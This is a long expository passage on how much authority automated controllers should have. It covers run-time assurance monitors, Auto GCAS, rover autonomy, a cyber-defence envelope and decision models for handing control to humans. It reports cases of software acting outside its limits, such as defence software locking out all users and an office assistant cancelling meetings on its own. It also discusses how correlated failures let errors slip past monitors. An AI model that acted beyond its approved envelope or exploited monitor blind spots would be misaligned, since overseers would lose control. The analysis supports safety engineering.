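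The lost-link profile assumed that the aircraft could still fly. This Predator's engine had stopped, so it could not reach the safe state the profile was meant to provide. Its power-saving rule made matters worse by turning off the equipment that would have told people where it was, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode turns off its instruments to keep its radio working. US accident investigators later recommended that every uncrewed aircraft's transponder run on emergency or battery power. The 2006 accident shows that engineers need to test a fallback together with the faults likely to trigger it, though a single case can't show how often lost-link procedures fail today.

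### The pumping station and its false alarms

At the pumping station, the controller shuts the pumps down at minute 25 if the operator has not answered. The temperature reaches 90 °C just as the shutdown finishes, so a real station would need to start the shutdown earlier to leave a margin.

The controller should also use the temperature and its rate of rise, instead of a fixed time, to decide when to start the shutdown. If the station heated up by 2 °C a minute, the five-minute shutdown would add 10 °C, so the controller would have to start it at 80 °C. The station would reach that temperature after only ten minutes.

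The stopped station must also meet the other conditions for a safe state. A two-hour tank downstream supplies customers until minute 150. The technician arrives at minute 50, which leaves 100 minutes to repair the cooling and restart the pumps. If the work takes longer, customers lose their water even though the shutdown protected the station.

An earlier shutdown leaves more margin, but it gives the operator less time to recognise a false alarm. Suppose that faulty readings cause twenty false alarms for every real cooling failure. An operator who answers in time always recognises a false alarm and keeps the pumps running, and always orders a shutdown in a real failure. By minute 20, 80% of answers have arrived, and by minute 25, 90%. Each shutdown costs 10 units and damage costs 500:

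| Rule | Cost of one real failure | Cost of twenty false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down only with approval | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Shut down at minute 25 if nobody answers | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Shut down at minute 20 if nobody answers | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Shut down at once | 10 | 200 | 210 |

The 59 units in the first row are the average loss when nine cases out of ten end in a shutdown and the tenth ends in damage. Shutting down at minute 25 results in a lower average loss than requiring approval as long as there are fewer than 49 false alarms for each real failure. If the controller shuts down at once, even five false alarms for each real failure are too many.

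These totals hold only if an operator can usually answer. If the link is down, nobody can dismiss a false alarm, so all twenty end in a shutdown whether or not the controller waits, and the total is 210 units. A controller that needed approval would do worse, because the one real failure would add 500 units.

The owner can reduce false alarms by fitting a second thermometer and shutting down only when both show overheating. But if one sticks at a low reading, it will block a needed shutdown. With three thermometers and a rule that any two can trigger the shutdown, a single broken one can't stop the pumps by itself or block a needed shutdown.

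## The view that the machine may act within limits approved in advance

A controller that may only stop has to stop even when a better option is available. At the pumping station, running the pumps at half speed would keep water flowing and give people more time to answer, but a controller restricted to its fallback can't choose that. On the third view, the controller could run the pumps at half speed if people had approved this beforehand and set the temperatures at which it may do so. Outside those limits, the controller uses its fallback.

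### Deciding at leisure

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, the ground collision avoidance system took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

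The instructor recognized the danger and sent the right instruction over a working radio, but nobody in the cockpit was awake to carry it out. The people who approved the automatic pull-up had far longer to think than the instructor did. In 1995, 19 years before the system entered service, researchers were already measuring when pilots would want such a recovery.

Supporters of approved limits generalise from cases like this one. They argue that a decision made beforehand can draw on simulations, flight tests and debate between specialists, which are impossible in ten seconds. The decision also applies to every later occasion of the same kind, which makes it worth the effort. It can also leave a record of who approved which limit and why. Supporters use this to answer the strict view's objection about responsibility, because the approver knew what the machine would do and could have refused.

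Advance approval works only if it is specific. An owner who authorises a controller to "keep the station safe" leaves almost every decision to the controller. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater autonomy requires more structure, because average performance is a poor guide when rare failures cause most of the losses. Under its scheme, a system gains authority only where each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person who receives the problem. At the pumping station, these could be the temperature reading, the shutdown and the operator on call. The article argues for a design for generative AI in settings such as logistics and power grids, but doesn't test whether the scheme prevents accidents.

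### Run-time assurance

Engineers can't test a complex controller, such as a neural network, in every situation it might meet. Commercial aviation makes the problem severe, because designers have to address any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Run-time assurance gets round it by placing a simpler, well-tested mechanism between the controller and the machine. In its commonest form the arrangement has four parts:

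- The primary controller proposes actions. It may be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.
- The monitor checks whether the machine could still recover after the proposed action.
- The backup controller carries out a tested recovery, such as braking or pulling up.
- The switch passes on the proposed action if the monitor accepts it, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

Engineers can focus their proof on the last three parts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining that controller. Hobbs and Li therefore consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published a standard for using run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft, followed by a second version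 in 2021.

The monitor has to look ahead. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. Let A be the set of acceptable states, such as every position in which the car is not touching the wall. Let B be a set of safe states inside A in which the backup can hold the machine indefinitely, such as parked or circling. Finally, let φ(t; x) be the state that the machine reaches if it starts in state x and the backup runs it for a time t. If the backup needs a time T to finish, x is recoverable when

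φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B

The first half means that nothing goes wrong on the way to the safe state, and the second means that the machine gets there. Before each action, the monitor predicts the resulting state and applies both tests to it. The action goes ahead if the predicted state passes. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state, which passed the tests one step earlier. The machine therefore never enters a state from which the backup has no proven way to reach the safe state, whatever the primary controller proposes.

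For a car that slows by 4 metres per second every second when braking, the condition is speed² ≤ 2 × 4 × distance. At 50 metres from an obstacle, the car may travel at up to 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The monitor can enforce this limit without information about why the primary controller commanded a higher speed.

Switching fully to the backup can be abrupt. A gentler filter selects the safe action closest to the one the controller or pilot commanded. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter on an experimental F-16, which runs continuously and changes commands as little as possible. These filters generally need more computing power, and a pilot may find the backup's single familiar manoeuvre easier to understand and trust.

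The arrangement also relies on the monitor and the controller not failing in the same situations. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes this point about AI models that write software and then check it:

chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

Suppose that the writer makes a dangerous error in 10% of situations and the checker would miss such an error in 10% of situations. If these failures are independent, 1% of situations end in an undetected error. Now suppose that neither fails in the easy half of situations, and that each fails independently in 20% of the hard half. Each still fails 10% of the time on average, but errors go undetected in 2% of situations. A company that used one AI model to write both a controller and its monitor would risk this kind of overlap in failures.

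### A limit for the pumping station

The station's monitor reads the thermometer once a minute and needs a temperature at which the shutdown will still finish in time:

| Allowance | Amount | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Damage begins | | 90 °C |
| Heating during the five-minute shutdown | 5 °C | 85 °C |
| Heating before the next check | 1 °C | 84 °C |
| Thermometer reads too low | 2 °C | 82 °C |

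If the reading is just under 82 °C, the true temperature is below 84 °C. A minute later it is below 85 °C, and a shutdown started at that point finishes with the temperature still below 90 °C. So the controller may keep the pumps running while the reading is under 82 °C and must shut them down once the reading reaches 82 °C.

The margins leave the operator less time to answer. If the thermometer is accurate, the station reaches 82 °C at minute 22, three minutes before the last possible moment. Fewer than 90% of the operator's answers arrive by minute 22, so the controller will shut down without an answer somewhat more often.

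An envelope can make up for this by allowing more than one response. At half speed the station heats by 0.5 °C a minute. If it heats at the same rate during the shutdown, the allowances shrink to 2.5 °C, 0.5 °C and 2 °C, and the limit rises to 85 °C. If the controller slows the pumps as soon as the cooling fails, the station reaches that limit at minute 50, when the technician arrives. The two-hour tank downstream then lasts four hours, assuming customers use as much water as the pumps deliver at full speed.

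The monitor would judge each proposal by the temperature it could lead to. At a reading of 84 °C, it would let the controller continue at half speed, because the shutdown would end at 89 °C even in the worst case. It would reject a return to full speed, which could end at 92 °C.

All of this depends on the model of the plant. If a second fault made the station heat by 2 °C a minute at full speed, a monitor still set for 1 °C a minute could let the temperature reach 96 °C before the pumps stopped. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for a range of heating rates, but widening the range lowers the limit and leaves less room to operate.

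### Fighter aircraft that pull up at the last moment

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is run-time assurance with a pilot as the primary controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the ground, the system pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, so engineers could test it thoroughly, whereas a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres.

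Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, and it stays inactive during mid-air refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it relies on has failed. If it stayed active after such a failure, a faulty navigation unit might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can switch it off. When the system can't rely on its own information, the pilot is therefore no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

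The same ranking explains why the system waits so long. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an early recovery would ruin a legitimate manoeuvre. For the 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Designers concluded from the results that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could succeed, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

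The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own page, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, the same number of pilots as Hobbs and Li. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. The rescue counts leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't confirm that estimate, but they are strong evidence that the approved action works in real emergencies.

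The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft. Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Civil aviation has approved a much broader set of actions based on much less experience. Garmin's Autoland can take over a light aircraft whose pilot stops responding, choose an airport, speak to the control tower and land. More than 2,500 aircraft carry it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That was in December 2025, when a private plane lost cabin pressure near Denver and air traffic control couldn't reach its two pilots. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the plane's owner said the pilots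 had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned.

### What a Mars rover decides for itself

Operators on Earth cannot stop a Mars rover before it hits a rock a metre away. NASA normally sends its rovers a plan for a Martian day or more, so each plan has to allow the rover to deal with whatever it encounters while driving.

Engineers choose the Perseverance rover's destination on Mars, mark areas it must avoid and set safety limits, such as how far it may tilt. The rover photographs the ground ahead, maps its height and compares possible paths. It estimates how far its body would tilt on each path and whether its underside would clear the rocks, and rejects paths that break the limits. If no path passes, it stops and waits for Earth. In its first Martian year (687 Earth days) after landing in 2021, Perseverance checked the ground this way for 88% of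 the 17.7 kilometres it drove.

The rovers also choose some scientific targets. Since May 2016 Curiosity, an older rover, has been able to pick rocks for an instrument that fires a laser and analyses the light. Scientists describe the kind of rock they want, and software looks for a match in the rover's pictures. In early use the software hit the desired material 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% for aiming blind. A bad choice wastes some time and a few laser shots. By contrast, scientists on Earth decide which rocks Perseverance should core, because the rover has a limited number of sample tubes and can't empty a sealed one for reuse.

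On 19 June 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 411 metres in a single autonomous drive, then a record. On 8 and 10 December, it drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, had planned from orbital images. The planning took place on Earth, and engineers ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover before sending them. The AI model therefore took over part of the human planners' work, but this did not change what the rover was allowed to decide on its own.

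A rover that estimates its position from images of the passing ground gradually loses accuracy, and on a long drive the error can exceed 35 metres. It may then stop early because it might be near a forbidden area. In February 2026 NASA began using software that lets Perseverance match its panoramas to an orbital map and find its position to within about 25 centimetres. With a more accurate position, the rover can safely use more of the ground engineers have already approved, so they didn't have to relax any safety limit.

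### A neural network that cools a data centre

In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let a learned controller run the cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version had only recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to apply them.

Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the controller picks the combination that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints written by the operators. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with enough certainty. The data centre's local control system then checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. This second check resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, and it still works if the controller or its connection sends a wrong command.

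Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the system can also leave it automatically if it detects a problem. Either way, the cooling then runs on the site's ordinary rules, so nobody has to set valves by hand while working out what happened. The operators also kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings for more reliability.

Energy savings rose from about 12% to around 30% over the first months as the system gathered data. In a later trial with the equipment maker Trane, which DeepMind published in 2022, a learned controller saved about 9% and 13% at two other sites. Chemical manufacturing has gone further towards permanent use. A learned controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant's owner formally adopted it in March 2023. These results, which the companies reported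 themselves, show that learned controllers can work usefully inside fixed limits, but energy savings are little evidence of how well the limits would hold in a rare emergency.

### An envelope for cyber defence

A pumping station can express much of its envelope as a temperature. Software that defends a computer network needs a more complicated one, because the same action can be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a hospital's patient records. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a car's automation is designed to work. Their version has four dimensions:

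envelope ⊆ assets × times × data × actions

Each permission is a combination of all four. One of their examples, for a company's security team, looks like this:

| Dimension | Within the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines not in live use; isolated test accounts | Customer-facing services; powerful live accounts |
| Times | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration and change freezes |
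| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

The limits can change under rules that people set beforehand. For example, the controller might temporarily be allowed to isolate a live machine if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the controller itself is intact. This makes the limits more useful during an attack, but it also gives an attacker a reason to fake the signs that widen them.

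The defending software is always in one of four control states:

- Advisory: it proposes an action and a person approves it.
- Reversible automated: it acts alone if people can undo the action within a set time, for example by releasing a computer from quarantine.
- High-impact automated: it takes a serious step that people authorised beforehand, such as freezing an account that a critical service uses, and they must review it afterwards.
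- Halt: it stops acting and keeps only minimal authority.

The advisory state is the gate from the strict view, and the halt state resembles a safe stop. Kang and colleagues therefore incorporate the first two views into the third, and the stakes and circumstances determine which applies.

They also turn human oversight into a number, the probability that a qualified person overrides the system within a time limit τ, given its control state s and the time t:

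P(s, t) = Pr(qualified override within τ | s, t)

A company would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledged calls, whether the override channels worked and who was on duty. At the pumping station, the figure is 0.9 for a limit of 25 minutes and 0.8 for 20. Kang and colleagues then use it to structure the inquiry after an incident:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the envelope) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if safeguards failed)

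A higher L means the organisation using the system bears more responsibility, but L isn't meant to set damages. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. The seven safeguards in the last term include tamper-evident logs, independent testing and regular rehearsals of override and rollback.

Kang and colleagues applied the proposal only on paper, to two scenarios. In the first, software mistakes the bulk renaming of files during an approved data migration for ransomware and cuts off an important server, but staff can override and undo the action in time. In the second, maintenance disrupts a clock, causing valid one-time login codes to fail. The software treats the failures as a suspected attack and locks out all of an organisation's users, and staff learn of the lockout only after it has happened.

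In both scenarios the action fell outside the declared envelope, but the software took it because it had no signal that maintenance or a migration was under way. An auditor could establish the breach afterwards, which helps to assign responsibility, but the customers would already have lost their service. To prevent the harm, the software needs to check every condition of the envelope before it acts, and return to the advisory state if it can't check one. Kang and colleagues recommend returning to that state when information about planned changes is missing. They would also remove organisation-wide lockouts from the actions that software may take alone.

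Ghanem proposes five tests for how much autonomy the machine should have in taking such an action: its consequences, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. In his proposal, people keep authority over the specification, accountability for the outcome and the power to halt the system. An organisation-wide lockout may be urgent, but it does badly on several of these tests.

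### The Patriot shootdowns

The main objection to approved limits is that people write them for the situations they expect. The US Patriot air defence system showed this problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its radar and computers classify approaching objects by features such as speed and flight path. The system can also engage some targets automatically, because a missile can arrive within a minute or so.

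On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many types of missile instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to identify friendly aircraft. The battery was also operating without its voice and data links to headquarters, so the crew couldn't check what they saw against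 a wider picture of the airspace.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, there would be about four such errors. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

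### What defenders of approved limits reply

Defenders can point out that a person approved the shot at the Tornado, as the strict view requires. But the crew had a minute to decide, poor information and training that favoured accepting the machine's answer. Requiring human approval did not save the aircraft, though more time or a link to someone with better information might have done so.

They can also argue that the fault lay in a badly drawn envelope. It specified what a hostile missile looks like but not when that description was reliable enough to act on. A better envelope would authorize the battery to fire only while its identification equipment was working, it had a link to headquarters, and the number of friendly aircraft nearby was within a set limit. Auto GCAS similarly stays inactive after an equipment failure.

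The comparison with Auto GCAS also exposes a weakness in the reply. An aircraft that pulls up unnecessarily usually loses only a few seconds, whereas a missile fired by mistake can destroy a friendly aircraft. Taking away a Patriot battery's authority to fire doesn't make it safe either, because the battery may be destroyed if the threat is real. Advance approval is most convincing where the approved action does little harm if the controller has misread the situation. Where both acting and waiting can kill people, whoever sets the limits has to foresee much more.

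A monitor also cannot always tell when a change in circumstances has made its rules unsuitable. This is harder than checking a proposed action against those rules. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 randomised, simulated trials of a separate layer of rule-checking software for robots. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. But when conditions gradually changed during a task, robots still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer.

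Firefighters drawing on the pumping station's water would be such a case. The monitor would shut the pumps down at 82 °C, as its designers intended. The controller would have no approved way to weigh a 500-unit pump against a burning building until someone added a rule for fires and a signal from the fire service.

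## The view that the controller should weigh acting against waiting

A controller could weigh the pump against the burning building if it had an estimate of what each was worth and the probability of losing it. On the fourth view, the controller should make this comparison every time. For each option, it multiplies the cost of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the option's expected cost. It then takes the option with the lowest expected cost.

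Supporters argue that fixed rules ignore how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose the pumping station's cooling alarm sounds on two nights. On the first, a second thermometer agrees, so the alarm is almost certainly real. On the second, the sensor has given false readings all week, and the chance of a real failure is 1%. A rule that shuts the pumps down at minute 25 would do so on both nights. But on the second night, keeping them running loses only 0.01 × 500 = 5 units on average, while shutting them down loses 10.

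Under a fixed rule, the controller also waits as long for an operator who is asleep as for one who has already opened the call. It keeps the same deadline whether a needless shutdown would waste ten units or leave a hospital without water. Engineers can write exceptions for such cases, but if probability, response time and harm each had ten levels, they would have to cover 1,000 combinations, whereas a single formula covers them all.

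### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read the user's email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing.

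Leaving out the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the help or doesn't. If u is the value of an outcome to the user, then

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of not acting = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

The two are equal at a threshold probability p*, above which the program should act:

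p* = harm of a needless action ÷ (harm of a needless action + benefit of a needed one)

Asking adds a third option. It annoys a user who wants nothing less than an unwanted action would, but it serves a user who wants help less well than simply helping. With these invented values, each option is best over some range of probabilities:

| Option | Value if the user wants help | Value if not | Best when p is |
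|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | Below 33% |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% to 75% |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | Above 75% |

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the program needs more certainty before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

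If LookOut asked a question and got no answer, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. How long it waited depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help. Doing nothing after a timeout is harmless when the worst result is an unopened calendar, but at the pumping station it would let the pumps overheat. LookOut's formula also had no term for losses caused by waiting for an answer.

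### An office assistant that waited too long

Late answers from users did damage in the Electric Elves, software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used in 2000. Each member had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for talks and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask.

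Once Friday had asked its user a question, it waited indefinitely for the answer. Colleagues sat in a meeting room while it waited to hear whether its user was coming. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped, but after one timeout Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and after another it volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

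Two other failures had little to do with the time limit. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It correctly followed a learned rule, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else.

The timeout had given decisions back to software that was bad at making them. Rather than cancel the research meeting, Friday would have done better to postpone it a little and give its user more time.

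### Handing over, taking back and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence made up of three moves:

- A: the controller makes the decision itself.
- H: it hands the decision to a human, usually for a limited time.
- D: it pays to buy time, for example by postponing a meeting.

The five-minute rule is H(5)A in this notation. Under HDHA, the controller asks a human, arranges more time if no answer comes, leaves the decision with the human a while longer, and then decides alone. The sequence ends as soon as the human or the controller makes the decision.

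To compare strategies, the model needs four inputs. The first is decision quality, Q(t), which is the expected value of the decision that the human or the controller would make at time t, allowing for mistakes. The second is the distribution of response times, P(t), which gives the chance of an answer at each moment. The third is the wait cost, W(t), the total cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t. The last is the price of D and the amount of time it buys. If the human has until time T and the controller then decides, the strategy's expected value is

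value of HA = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [Q_controller(T) − W(T)]

The integral covers the answers that arrive in time, each weighted by its probability, and the rest covers the cases in which nobody answers. A later T gives the human more chance to reply but increases the loss from waiting. Buying time moves that loss back to an earlier, lower point on its curve.

According to the model, the controller should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of a human decision. If losses mount at a steady rate and the human is equally likely to answer in any minute, this comparison never changes, so a controller that was right to hand over at the start should wait indefinitely. A timeout action is useful when delay becomes more harmful as time passes, as it does at the pumping station, where all the damage comes after a deadline.

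Buying time helps most when the human's chance of answering is moderate. If an answer is almost certain to come soon, the extra time is unnecessary, and if the human is unlikely to answer at all, it is wasted. The designers estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. With such figures, the model gave these values, where higher is better:

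| Situation | Act alone | Wait without limit | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user outside the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user outside the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which exaggerates the harm of a late meeting, so the rankings are more informative than the sizes of the losses. In the last row, asking the user is no better than acting alone because the user probably won't reply in time, and a delay adds a further loss.

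The new Friday used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy as events unfolded. This model lists the situations that could arise, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. An algorithm works backwards through it to find the best action for each situation. Friday's model had about 2,800 situations for a single meeting, most of them differing only in the time.

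Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier blunders. Ten people used the system heavily over seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most of its remaining mistakes were asking the user a few minutes too soon. Some users started arriving early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. This evidence is useful because real people used the system every day, but they worked in the designers' own institute, and a mistake usually risked wasting only half an hour.

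The model also fits some evidence from robotics. In an experiment by Michael Goodrich and colleagues, remotely driven robots with more autonomy lost less performance when their operators neglected them. Scerri and colleagues' equations produced curves of the same general shape, though they drew the curves after the results were known.

### Higher stakes and fewer questions

Scerri and colleagues found that as they raised the cost of rescheduling a meeting, the number of situations in which Friday would ask its user for help increased and then fell. One might instead expect a controller to ask for help more often as its mistakes become more serious.

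When rescheduling caused little disruption, a mistaken delay hardly mattered, so Friday decided alone. When rescheduling was very disruptive, it was very likely the wrong choice, so Friday again had little reason to ask. Friday asked most often when the disruption was moderate, because either choice might be right.

Friday also asked more questions and then fewer as the designers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. At the highest penalties, it acted alone because the user might not reply quickly enough, even though this time it was not confident and its judgement was poor. A controller that minimises expected penalties can therefore be most independent where the penalty for delay is highest. Supporters of the strict view would want a person in charge of those decisions.

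### The pumping station with a doubtful alarm

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the station's cooling alarm is real. A shutdown costs 10 units and damage costs 500, as before. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- As before, the operator answers by minute 25 in 90% of cases, whether or not the alarm is real, and always makes the right decision if she does.
- A shutdown costs the same whether or not the station needed it, and it always works if it starts by minute 25.
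- Waiting until minute 25 does no harm in itself.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once (A) | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, with no timeout action (H) | 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500) | 17.7 |
| Wait, then shut down at minute 25 if nobody has answered (H(25)A) | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 | 3.7 |

The third option leads to the smallest loss because a real failure ends in a shutdown whoever orders it, while most false alarms end with the operator keeping the pumps running. Consulting the operator without a timeout action leads to a larger loss than never consulting her.

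Now let a shutdown cost 100 units, perhaps because customers have no other supply. Shutting down at once costs 100, waiting without a timeout action costs 42, and waiting with one costs 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 37. It becomes worth looking for a way to buy time. Suppose that reducing the load on the pumps costs one unit per alarm and cuts late answers from 10% to 2%. The expected cost falls to

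1 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 100 = 32.4

The extra time reduces the expected loss from needless shutdowns by 5.6 units, while the step that provides it adds a loss of one unit. With a shutdown loss of only 10 units, the same step would have saved 0.56 units and not been worth taking. The step breaks even when the shutdown loss is about 18 units.

### The threshold at the last safe moment

At minute 25, if nobody has answered, the controller can no longer buy information by waiting. Let p be the probability that damage will follow if it does nothing, C the cost of shutting down, and L the loss that a shutdown would avoid. Shutting down costs C for certain, and running on costs p × L on average. The controller should therefore shut down if C < p × L, which means

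p > C ÷ L = 10 ÷ 500 = 2%

This is Horvitz's threshold in another form. A needless shutdown does 10 units of harm and a needed one prevents a net 490, so p* is 10 ÷ (10 + 490), or 2%. This is why a timeout shutdown stopped reducing expected harm at 49 false alarms for every real failure, when only one alarm in 50, or 2%, was real. If a shutdown does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%.

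The probability has to be the one that holds at minute 25, which may differ from the one when the alarm first sounded. The operator's silence can itself be evidence. In the calculation above it wasn't, because she was equally likely to answer real and false alarms. But suppose operators answer 90% of real alarms and, because some false ones look obviously false from the control room, only 50% of those. After 25 minutes of silence, the chance that the alarm is real is

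(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 8%

The controller should still shut down if that costs 10 units, but should keep the pumps running if it costs 100.

### Authority switching in simulated drones

Most work of this kind assumes that a person who has control will use it. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, add the possibility that a person who ought to step in won't. In their model, the controller is flying the machine, and p is the chance that the human takes over without being asked. If B is the future cost that human control would save, h the human's cost of taking over and a the controller's cost of requesting it, two comparisons follow:

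- It is worth relying on the human to step in if p × B > h.
- It is better to request a handover than to rely on this if (1 − p) × B > a.

Relying on the human can be the best choice only if p is at least h ÷ (h + a). With the test values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, this threshold is 60%. Below it, the controller should either keep control or ask for a handover.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method in three-second simulations of a drone that could move only up and down. They used a second control program as the human and set its chance of stepping in at 30%, then 70%, then 40%. Over 1,000 runs, the method's average value on the cost function, where lower is better, was 40.5. The average was 43.2 with the simulated human in charge throughout and 45.6 with the controller in charge, so the method reduced it by about 6% and 11%. Banik and Hovakimyan claim reductions of 35% and 47% in their conclusion,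 but the results in their table don't support those figures.

A simpler rule, which brought in the human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target, did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, although this rule switched less often than theirs (0.92 times per run against 1.8). A related paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), tests the approach on other linear systems, which are mathematical models with proportional responses. Neither set of results shows how well the method would work with a tired operator or a bad radio link.

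*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using transfer-of-control strategies for assistants built on language models, which now send messages and change bookings for their users. Such an assistant would need to estimate whether its actions are reversible, what its tools might do unexpectedly and whether its user is available.

### Where the numbers come from

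Critics can object that someone has to make up the costs. An accountant can price a burnt-out pump, but there is no agreed price for a flooded home or an injured technician. A precise result such as 3.7 can make these guesses look like measurements.

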